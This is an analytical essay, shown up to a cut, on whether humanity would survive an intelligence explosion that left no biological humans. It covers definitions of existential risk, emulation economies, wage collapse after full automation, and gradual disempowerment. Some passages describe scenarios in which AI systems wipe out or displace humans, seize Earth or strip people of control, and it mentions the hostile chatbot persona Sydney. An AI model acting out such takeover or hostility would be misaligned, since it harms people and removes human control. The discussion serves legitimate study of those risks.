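# Whether humanity could survive an intelligence explosion without biological humans

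## What "humanity survives" can mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. Writers disagree about whether humanity would have survived if such a period ended with minds still active on Earth but no biological humans, meaning members of *Homo sapiens* with organic bodies and brains. They disagree partly because they expect different futures and partly because they mean different things by "humanity". Some mean the species. Others mean the people alive today, even if their minds no longer run on organic brains, or a civilisation that other beings could continue.

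### The intelligence explosion

The basic reasoning goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

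Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Later writers have mostly treated such a machine as a possible threat to human survival. In the same passage, Good declined to guess what principles later machines would work on, since other machines would design them.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010), whose title is another name for the intelligence explosion. He distinguished three levels of machine: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each step holds only if nothing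 intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the argument does not depend on the short timetables that people often attach to it. It does depend on being able to compare the intelligence of a person with that of a machine, which Chalmers admits someone might dispute.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose machine researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Running at twice the speed, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling before speed became infinite, but Chalmers thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

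Parts of this loop exist in late 2026. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models lead 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of a few days. People still choose the research priorities there. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

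### Four meanings of survival

If the loop did close, at least four different things might survive it or fail to.

- Species survival: a population of biological humans able to reproduce continues to exist.
- Personal survival: the individuals alive at the time of the transition go on living, in whatever form.
- Survival of human values: beings that descend from humans, biologically or culturally, carry on what humans had reason to care about.
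- Human control: humans, or persons continuous with them, still decide what happens to them and to their world.

The human species can survive even when the individual people in it do not. Everyone who was alive in 1800 is dead, yet there are more humans now than ever. The reverse would happen if medicine stopped ageing and nobody could have children again. The people alive today would go on living, but they would be the last humans.

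Values could outlast both. For example, machines that learned from human books, laws and friendships might keep up science and music and look after one another long after the last human had died. This scenario is logically consistent, whether or not it is realistic.

If machines managed the land and made every important decision, humans living there in comfort would have kept their species and their lives but lost control. People could also keep control and lose what they valued. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everybody agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but turned out to be dismal.

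### Earth-originating intelligent life

Much of the literature takes its vocabulary from Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) called a risk existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom sorted such outcomes into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, a condition well beyond present human limits. In a "shriek", an extremely narrow form of posthumanity arrives. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

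Bostrom would count a crunch as an existential disaster even if ordinary humans lived on Earth for as long as the planet stayed habitable, because the species would have permanently lost its chance to become something more.

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life because, he says, nobody has shown that the biological category of a species matches what is worth valuing. He argues that if people altered themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

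The paper's estimates show how much the choice of words matters. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years makes at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. For biological humans who settle the reachable universe, Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life. If future minds run mainly on computers, the lower bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience, which is 10²⁰ times as much. If we accept this way of counting, nearly all the possible value of the future lies in beings that are not biological humans. But it assumes that the value of lives adds up, that it does not matter when a life happens, and that future lives count as much as present ones. Bostrom offers these assumptions as a simplification and does not argue for them in the paper. A reader who cares mainly about people who already exist has no reason to be moved by the larger number.

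Not every machine civilisation would count as humanity surviving. In one of Bostrom's examples of a failed future, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but the machines lack consciousness. Such a world might be rich and highly capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. He classifies this as "flawed realization", in which a civilisation reaches the height of its technology but realises only a small part of the value it could have. He also points out that applying this category requires a judgement about value, whereas whether intelligent life has died out is a descriptive question.

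### Extinction with and without successors

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), the philosopher Torres compared Bostrom's 2002 definition with a simpler one also in use, on which an existential risk is a threat to the existence of our species. The two definitions mostly agree when humans die out and leave no successors, though they could differ if chimpanzees outlived us, perhaps after a long volcanic winter, and counted as intelligent life. They diverge when humans do leave successors, and Torres gives a counterexample to each.

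In the first case, natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a new species that is wiser, healthier and more altruistic. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so on the simple definition an existential catastrophe has occurred, even though the outcome seems good. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction.

In the second story, a religious extremist's mind is uploaded, meaning copied onto a computer. The copy multiplies, thinks far faster than people do, and builds its way up to superintelligence with its extremism intact. The resulting beings quickly destroy humanity, then colonise space and live happily ever after. Earth-originating intelligent life has not died out, and its potential has not been curtailed if potential is measured by technology and growth. Bostrom's wording would therefore not cover the violent destruction of the entire human race, which is the problem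 of bad extinction.

Bostrom could partly reply that his 2013 wording refers to the potential for *desirable* future development, and that a civilisation of successful zealots is not desirable. It is unclear how much this helps him, because Torres describes the killers as flourishing for ages afterwards, and a theory that adds up wellbeing over cosmic time would have to weigh that against one massacre at the start. Bostrom's 2002 list raises a related problem. Its "bangs" include a badly programmed superintelligence that wipes out humankind, for instance by converting the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. That machine is also intelligent and originated on Earth, so calling the event the end of Earth-originating intelligent life requires saying that the machine is not life, or not life of a kind that counts.

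Torres proposes defining the group at risk as "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This definition classifies both stories correctly. The arrival of the wise descendants is not a catastrophe, because they are a population worth caring about, while the arrival of the extremists is, because they killed the current population. But the definition depends on who "we" are. Torres had complained that "potential" means different things to a transhumanist, who wants humans to outgrow their biology, and an anarcho-primitivist, who wants them to go back to hunting and gathering. These two would presumably care about different future populations as well. Torres presents the definition as tentative, and it seems best to read it as showing that the disagreement is about which future populations to care about.

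### Emulations and the strict biological definition

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger tried to avoid such disputes by using the survival of the human species as their standard, because most computer scientists could agree on that outcome. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop it. They call a prepotent technology misaligned if it brings about conditions in which the species cannot survive.

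Even this standard doesn't settle whether humanity would be extinct if emulations were still running after the last biological human had gone. An emulation is a computer process that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Critch and Krueger leave the question open. They suspect that the answer makes little difference to most present-day safety work, though they allow that it could matter later. This is sensible for a research agenda, since a technique for keeping powerful AI from making the Earth uninhabitable is useful whichever answer is right. But someone judging a plan that ends with only emulations can't leave the question open, because the answer decides whether the plan succeeded.

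Humanity could die out on a planet that stayed habitable if people had the power to prevent their extinction at every point and never used it. Critch and Krueger call this willful extinction and largely set it aside, and later writers tend to omit the distinction. For anyone who holds that emulations are not human, willful extinction would include a world in which everyone chose to become an emulation and nobody had children again.

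*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) sets the strictest threshold for human extinction, which is that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. By this definition, humanity would not be extinct after a catastrophe that killed billions, or after people lost the ability to reproduce, as long as someone was still alive. In the second case, species survival as defined above would already have failed. An advantage of the definition is that one could in principle check it by counting.

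The paper treats biological extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. It acknowledges that an analyst who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. It also lists two other endpoints: the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humans may be numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines does not count as disempowerment so long as people can still take them back.

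Sienicki and Sienicki write the overall existential event *E* as the union of the three:

*E* = *E*(extinction) ∪ *E*(collapse) ∪ *E*(disempowerment)

To avoid *E*, humanity has to avoid all three endpoints, and the chance of doing so depends on how they are related. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding each one is 90 percent. If the endpoints were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 73 percent. If the same failure tended to cause all three, it could be as high as 90 percent, and if no two ever occurred together, it would be 70 percent. A low estimate for extinction alone is therefore weak evidence that humans will keep a say in their future.

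### Chalmers's four outcomes

These authors mostly ask what would count as a disaster. Chalmers asks what place people could have if they found themselves in a world with AI+ or AI++. He sees four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Chalmers dismisses extinction as plainly undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. Under isolation, humans go on living with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one or both live in virtual worlds. He expects many people to find this unattractive, as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism. Under inferiority, humans and machines share a world and humans are the lesser party. He doubts this would work, because the machines would run so much faster, and thinks it would greatly diminish the significance of human lives. It might be more bearable if the machines valued human happiness above everything else,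 but he would still much prefer to be their peer.

That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. They might enhance their brains directly, or first emulate them on computers and then enhance the emulations. Chalmers thinks that in the long run, people who wanted to keep pace with nonbiological systems would probably have to give up their biological core entirely. They could do this by scanning the brain or by replacing it piece by piece, and he argues that a person could survive piece-by-piece replacement.

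The outcome Chalmers likes best and the one he likes least may both end with no biological humans, so someone who counted only members of *Homo sapiens* could not tell them apart. By the standard of personal survival, people live through the first and die in the second, provided that the person who comes out of the process is the one who went in. His two middle options, isolation and inferiority, both keep the species, though under inferiority it may well lose control. He dislikes these two for reasons of dignity and significance, and a reader who cares more about having grandchildren might rank the four differently.

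### Room for biological humans, and whether it would matter

The claim that an intelligence explosion leaves no place for biological humans may be a prediction or a judgement about how much losing them would matter, and the two need different support.

The prediction concerns physics, economics and the aims of machines. Critch and Krueger support it with a physical argument from what they call human fragility. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most of the states a powerful technology might push the Earth into would therefore kill people, and a technology that nobody had taken care to make safe would probably push it into one of them. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by considering an AI system's values. He writes that if a powerful AI system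 values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence, humans cannot expect to survive in the long run.

Both arguments are conditional. Critch and Krueger accept that enough care and coordination might permanently keep the Earth within limits humans can tolerate, but they do not estimate the odds. Sienicki and Sienicki add that humans are scattered across the planet and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so anyone predicting extinction must explain why every surviving group would fail, which is much harder than explaining why civilisation would. Even with ample physical room, people may have nowhere to live if they cannot earn a living or if whoever holds power does not want them there.

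No finding on any of this could show whether the disappearance of biological humans would be a loss, since people can agree on how likely it is and still disagree on whether it would be the worst event in history or matter little. Chalmers is unsure whether morality favours emulating and enhancing humans or creating an objectively better species, though he thinks human self-interest favours the first. Successionism is the view that replacement by suitable AI successors would be acceptable or good, and Torres has become one of its critics.

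The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, regards the future of humanity as a shared project made up of the search for knowledge, particular cultural traditions and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. He values that future partly for its connection with the past, which cannot be judged by how good later lives are. Torres's happy extremists would do badly by this standard because they ended the project by force. Successors whom people had raised and chosen might do better. However, Adams was writing in 1989 about human generations, and the passage leaves open whether a machine could take the place of a grandchild.

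The prediction and the judgement affect each other in practice. Critch and Krueger argue that the danger to biological humans falls as people put more coordinated effort into protecting them. People who believe that nothing of value would be lost have little reason to make that effort. Bostrom argues that, because present ideas about value may be confused, it is very important to keep the ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it later. He applies this to existential catastrophe, which by his definition need not include the end of *Homo sapiens*. The reasoning seems to extend to that case too, because a civilisation that keeps its biological humans can still decide later that it could do without them, but may be unable to reverse their loss.

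## Moravec and Hanson: economies in which people cannot earn a living

The oldest version of the prediction that machines will displace people requires competition but no hostile machines. In this version, machines do every job more cheaply, people stop earning, and in time the land and energy that kept them alive go to uses that pay better. Its best-known early advocate was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who set out the argument in *Mind Children* (1988) and developed it over the next decade.

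### Moravec's retirement plan

According to *Mind Children*, our distant ancestors passed on nearly everything in their genes. Later humans came to depend on knowledge kept in brains, libraries and computers, though living people still had to maintain it. Moravec expected machines to take over that maintenance, including building and improving other machines. He calls this a "genetic takeover" and writes that human DNA will then "find itself out of a job", in passages quoted on organism.earth.

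Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes what would happen to people in the meantime. In his scenario, robots run farming and manufacturing while people make a living by entertaining one another. The entertainers can buy food only if money flows back to them from the farms and factories. Today it does, because the people who work there spend their wages on concerts and haircuts, but robots don't buy these things. As the last human workers leave, money piles up in the industries, and in the extreme case the warehouses fill with goods that nobody can afford.

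Moravec thought this picture incomplete, because companies have owners. Shareholders collect dividends whether or not their firms employ people, so they could go on paying for services. The result would resemble a feudal society in which robots were the serfs and people without shares lived by serving the gentry. He did not expect a majority of voters to put up with that. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had already suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec described another route, in which governments would tax the robot companies, pay the money out as social security pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

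Under this plan, people around 2050 would be rich and formally in charge. Robots would have no vote, and humans' main political task would be to protect their pensions. Lawmakers would build corporate law into the companies' own decision-making, including a duty to suppress rogue firms and a rule that breaks up firms that grow too large. Moravec thought this control would be limited, because heavy taxes would drive companies away from a community, and companies that learned how to please their customers would also learn to steer them, much as adults steer toddlers. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his later book *Robot*, describes companies that people own only in name and compares humans to animals in a nature preserve, or pets. Humans would survive, both as a species and as individuals, but they would have little control.

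Moravec did not expect even this to last. In his scenario, taxes and competition push the companies to do their research in space, where sunlight is constant and the vacuum suits machines. Some parent firms then fail, and their space divisions carry on without customers, taxes or voters. Their built-in laws rarely apply to the situations they meet there, and they redesign themselves as they like. People who have chosen to become machines join them, since Moravec would have required anyone who did so to leave Earth. Anything that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be taken apart for its materials, so the space economy grows faster than Earth's, and the machines in it eventually want Earth too.

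In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec agreed that the arrangement on Earth was unstable and said he did not think humanity would "last long under these conditions". This did not trouble him, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children.

In Moravec's story, people lose their wages by about 2050 but keep an income until then because they have votes and legal title. Their end comes later, when stronger beings outside the law take the Earth, and is not caused by a failure of the labour market. Moravec mentions that Earth's companies might have to defend the planet, and the only reason he gives for expecting that defence to fail is that the machines outside grow faster. His dates deserve little trust, since he expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, but the economic argument does not rely on those dates.

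The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* objects that nothing makes this future necessary, because people could refuse to build the machines. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, people destroy most of the machines they have. Moravec answered Platt that nobody would be imposing anything, because people would freely choose to buy a cleaning robot, then a cleverer one. This fairly describes how a society could reach an outcome that none of its members had chosen, but it doesn't show that a society which saw the danger couldn't stop.

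### Bostrom on what competition removes

Moravec expected the machines in space to keep much of the human character, because trustworthy beings find it easier to trade. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, was less sure. He imagined a time when people can upload their minds, copy them, and connect parts of one mind to parts of another. A competitive upload might rent a module to do its arithmetic, then another to handle language, and finally one to make its personal decisions. Uploads that preferred to do these things themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and the others would gradually outcompete them. This could lead to the civilisation without consciousness that Bostrom counts as a failed future.

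In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, friendship, sport and dancing come naturally to people because these habits helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but he sees no guarantee that they will keep giving that advantage.

Average income rises only when output grows faster than the population. It has done so for two centuries, partly because people want few children and need years to raise them. Uploads could remove both limits on population growth. If 1,000 uploads hypothetically doubled their number every week, there would be more than 8 billion after 23 weeks. No economy could grow that fast, so income per head would fall until further copying became unaffordable. A government that promised every upload a minimum income and also allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

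Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares this to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to replicate, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220, because every part not needed for copying had become a disadvantage. A weakness of the analogy is that the dish rewarded a single ability and supplied everything else, whereas an economy has customers, laws and alliances, any of which may reward other abilities.

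Bostrom considers some of these. Art and play might survive as signals that prove ability by using up resources, like a peacock's tail, though he suspects that an auditor could certify the same ability with fewer resources. Beings that had kept human tastes might also join a winning coalition whose members could bind themselves permanently to protect one another. He claims only that we have no strong reason to expect competition to lead one way or the other by default.

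Bostrom's paper also distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. Beings with humanlike interests might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. But the species would survive only in the second outcome, and eight billion people who held a millionth of an enormous economy might live better than anyone does now.

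### Hanson's economy of emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson analyzes an economy of copyable minds called ems, short for emulations. He assumes that engineers learn to emulate human brains before they build other machines of human ability, that competition is strong, and that no authority restricts copying. An em's wage does not depend on whether it is the same person as the human it was copied from. Hanson forecasts this future but does not recommend it.

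The central step in the argument is that emulated workers can be copied. When human lawyers are scarce, their pay rises and stays high for years because new ones take a long time to raise and train. Suppose, with invented figures, that an emulated lawyer earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, including the computer, power, cooling and floor space. Anyone who makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the fee down to nearly $1. That dollar is the em's subsistence cost, which is the cost of keeping it in existence and working. A human lawyer of equal ability who asks for more finds no clients.

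Even if most emulated lawyers refused to be copied on such terms, copies of a single willing one could fill every vacancy. Hanson expects nearly all ems to be copies of perhaps a thousand people or fewer, selected by competition for being productive and for accepting a life that consists mostly of work. A worldwide limit on copying could stop this process, but a limit in one country would tend to move the work elsewhere.

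Although wages are low, Hanson thinks this economy might double in size every month or so, because factories can produce its workers. Biological humans earn almost nothing from work and live as retirees, away from the dense cities where the ems run, but they start out owning most of the wealth. If a person's investments merely kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. But someone who entered the period with no property, no insurance and nobody to help could starve.

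Hanson's typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. He suggests that the whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, and he does not claim to know what comes after it. Retired humans would need their property to stay safe throughout that era, while the ems experienced up to two thousand years of history.

The wage argument applies to any cheap substitute for human labour, not only to emulations. *Superintelligence 17*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises "Of horses and men", a part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that makes this broader argument. Bostrom assumes that the substitutes arrive quickly, that there is little regulation, and that the law protects property strongly. Under these assumptions, human pay falls to about the price of the substitute, and owners of capital receive all the income. Horses went through something similar when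 engines took over their work, though they were worse placed than people would be because they could not own capital.

### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Many economists answer that people will always have work, because of comparative advantage. Producers have a comparative advantage in a good when they give up less to make it than another producer would, even if the other is better at making everything. When each side specialises this way and they trade, both can have more than they would alone. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) accepts this principle but argues that it does not protect anyone's standard of living, because it puts no lower limit on wages.

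An invented example shows how both can be right. In one hour, a machine can clean 20 rooms or make 100 machine parts, while a person can clean 2 rooms or make 1 part. The machine is better at both jobs. But each room the machine cleans means 5 fewer parts, while each room the person cleans means only half a part fewer, so the person should do the cleaning.

The person's earnings depend on how many machines there are. At first chips are scarce, and a machine rents for $100 an hour. Later, manufacturers have built so many machines that the rent has fallen to the cost of running one, which is 10 cents an hour for land and energy.

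| Invented figures | Machines scarce | Machines plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of a machine for one hour | $100 | $0.10 |
| Price of cleaning one room | $5 | $0.005 |
| Price of one machine part | $1 | $0.001 |
| A person's pay for ten hours of cleaning | $100 | $0.10 |
| A person's pay for ten hours of making parts | $10 | $0.01 |
| Food for one person for one day | $10 | $2.40 |

The $2.40 figure also depends on the assumption that the land and energy needed to feed a person for a day could instead run one machine for 24 hours. In that case, no landowner will grow the food for less than they could earn by powering the machine.

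When machines are plentiful, the person still has a comparative advantage in cleaning, which pays them ten times as much as making parts would. Anyone who wants a job can have one, but a day's pay buys one twenty-fourth of a day's food.

When labour costs almost nothing, food becomes cheaper but not almost free. In the example, it falls to about a quarter of its old price. Cheap labour reduces only the part of the price that pays for labour. The part that pays for land and energy remains, and it can rise as more machines compete for them.

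In general, people can live on their wages only if they produce at least as much with the land and energy they use as a machine would with the same resources. In the example, a person cleans 20 rooms on a day's food, and a machine cleans 480. Barnett expects machines to eventually produce more than people with the same resources. People get tired, lose concentration and forget things, so he thinks a machine without those faults would produce more per unit of energy even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

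The example leaves out who owns the field. A person who owned enough land to grow a day's food each day could eat what it produced, or rent it to the machines for $2.40 a day and buy food. Either way, they would not need to earn a wage.

### Models of wages after full automation

Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y*:

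*Y* = *A L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*A* is the level of technology; *L* is labour, counting people and AGIs together; *K* is capital, such as factories and railways; and *W* is land or anything else that investment cannot increase. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which in this formula is *aY*/*L*.

With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the wage falls to about 6 percent of its old level if AGIs multiply the workforce by 1,000 while capital stays the same. Barnett thinks something like this could happen for a time, because the world's computing power doubles every few years and nobody could double a railway network that fast. If capital also grows a thousandfold, output and the rent on each hectare both rise about 500 times, and the wage falls only by half. Relative to rent, the wage falls to a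 thousandth of its old level.

Better technology raises wages. In this example, it would only have to double to restore wages to their original level, though it would not make land affordable again. Barnett thinks that AGIs could speed up invention enough for wages to rise for many years. He doubts that this can continue forever, because growth of even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows down, more workers mean lower pay. Settling space would only delay this, because the volume that ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population that copies itself grows exponentially.

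Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below what a family needed to live, workers died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. AGIs would remove this floor on wages because they could keep working for less than it costs to feed a human. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal judgements, and the formula contains no dates. He adds that he is writing about wages and does not predict that people will starve.

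The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a milder conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), though he also assumes that computers could do all economically valuable work. In his model, computing power keeps growing, and work is divided into "bottleneck" tasks, which are essential for continued growth, and "supplementary" tasks, which are not. The economy automates every bottleneck task but may leave some supplementary tasks to people. According to Fortune (2026), he explains that much of today's work may never be important enough to spend computing power on.

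In the long run, output in this model is proportional to the total of computing power and human work, with human work measured by the computing power needed to replace it. Suppose human work is equivalent to 1 unit, and computing power grows from 1 unit to 999. Labour's share of income drops from a half to a thousandth, but the wage doesn't fall, because the same work still saves the same amount of computing power. Average pay in Restrepo's model is higher after AGI than before it, although pay in particular occupations could still fall.

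The two models differ mainly over what is scarce. In Restrepo's model, output keeps growing in proportion to computing power, and no fixed input like Barnett's land limits its growth. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe Restrepo's results as predictions for a world with abundant computing resources. If computers and robots came to compete with farms for land and energy, a wage could still buy as much as before overall but less food. Restrepo's result is more plausible for the early decades and Barnett's for the distant future, but neither formula shows when the change would happen.

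Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel are more concerned with who owns the machines. Their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to collect in fewer hands unless governments tax it. A standard reply is that as capital builds up, workers become relatively scarce and their pay rises, which spreads the gains. Trammell and Patel argue that this would stop happening once capital can do everything workers do. The families who own the most at that point, and who save most of what they receive, would then pull further ahead. Trammell and Patel argue that preventing this would take steep taxes on capital and international cooperation to collect them.

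### What people could live on

Nobody in this dispute expects a shortage of output. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people also earn income from investments. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company working to automate labour, so they have an interest in an optimistic answer, but their point about income is sound. If the economy grew ten-thousandfold, a thousandth of its output would be ten times what the whole economy produced before.

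Others expect some jobs to last because customers want a human to do them. When asked what might stay scarce, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell begin with the "relational sector", meaning work valued partly for the contact with a person (*What remains scarce after AGI*, 2026). The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, gives the example of a doctor who acts mainly as a friend, persuader and motivational coach. He expects people who work well with machines to grow very rich and to pay others generously for such personal services.

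These jobs could pay very well, because machines cannot compete for work that customers want done by a human. But Moravec's warehouse problem still applies. A therapist and a violinist who hire each other cannot buy food unless somebody else brings in money from the land and the machines. Relational work therefore passes income from human owners, or from people who receive transfers, to people who have neither property nor transfers. If ems or AI systems with no particular liking for human company owned most of the wealth, demand for this work would shrink along with the human share of ownership.

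Income from property or taxes does not have this weakness, and the sums may be small. Suppose feeding everyone takes 10 percent of the land in the invented version of Barnett's economy. A 10 percent tax on land rents would then pay for that land however high rents went, because the tax would rise with them. Land earns a tenth of all income in that example, so the tax would stay at 1 percent of output. *Superintelligence 17* mentions another approach, in which the government buys each citizen a portfolio of shares at 18 and forbids its sale for some years.

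All of this assumes a limited number of claimants. Bostrom's welfare state goes bankrupt because uploads can create new recipients faster than any economy can grow. One remedy is to make parents provide for their offspring, including copies, out of their own wealth. Another is to pay only biological humans, who multiply slowly, although even slow growth would eventually have to stop on a fixed amount of land.

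Someone would also have to enforce the payments. Moravec relied on voters and Hanson on property rights, but either might fail to protect people who no longer do any of the work. Bostrom thought only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest authority, could protect humanlike beings permanently, because a country that spent resources on them would fall behind rivals that did not. Spending 1 percent of output on them would put a country at only a slight disadvantage, but that might be enough to defeat it eventually if the competition never ended.

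People's survival depends less on whether anyone needs their work than on whether they have another means of support. In the invented economy with plentiful machines, a person can find cleaning work every day and still starve, while a neighbour who owns a small field eats well without working. Humanity could survive for a very long time on rents, dividends and pensions, provided that people secured them before their labour lost its value and could still enforce their claims afterwards.

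## Gradual disempowerment: whether people could keep their property and rights

People who live on rents, dividends and pensions depend on institutions to honour their claims. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these institutions could stop doing so even if no AI system rebels and no government sets out to harm anyone. In their scenario, companies, officials and ordinary people hand over one task after another to machines that do it better. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but together the decisions leave humans unable to control the direction of their civilisation.

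### Why institutions have served people so far

People influence large institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because factories need workers and armies need soldiers, and both have to keep those people alive and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

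In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and workers' pay has stayed near 60 percent of output for over a century. If AI does the work, the money stops reaching workers, as in Moravec's story of the full warehouses, and businesses change what they produce to suit whoever receives it instead. Some recipients might be AI systems that own assets and buy things for themselves. A company that insisted on human decision-makers would fall behind faster rivals and bear the costs of minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which do not apply to software. Once students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

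States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this made governments more responsive. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army paid for schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would not depend on its people for revenue or have to worry that its police would refuse orders. AI could also draft laws and decide cases, and the law might become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

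The paper uses "culture" to mean beliefs, customs, values and art. Culture has needed human minds to carry it, which has loosely limited the harm it could do. Communities ruined by their beliefs tended to lose out to their neighbours, and the beliefs disappeared too. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove this limit. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies slip into the character after a few lines of prompting. The evidence about culture is thinner than the evidence about taxes and armies. Sydney shows that machines can help a cultural pattern persist, but people also spread it because they found it fascinating, and it did little harm.

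### How a loss in one system weakens the others

Voters can tell the state to regulate companies, and journalists can expose officials. But companies can also use their money to influence legislation and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. AI companies could do the same, with more money as they replaced more workers.

Some remedies also move the problem from one system to another. Suppose voters respond to mass unemployment by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. This restores household incomes, but it makes citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on their earnings. If they also ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI media, officials gain a say in what people may read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would counter that, but it would also make it easier for anyone who can manipulate voters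 to capture the government.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test. A rentier state is one whose government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and needs little from its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent oil money on public jobs and free health care for citizens while allowing them little political influence. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that a government with outside income can ignore its citizens' views, but not that it will usually let them starve. Norway's history also fits the paper's advice to pass the tax while governments still have a reason to look after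 people. The test is only partial because all of these governments still rely on human police and officials, unlike an automated state.

### One household's income

A hypothetical couple with one child lives in a world where machines have taken over nearly all work. They own shares worth $750,000, which pay 4 percent, or $30,000 a year, and the state pays them another $30,000. They spend $24,000 a year on food, rent and heating. These figures are invented.

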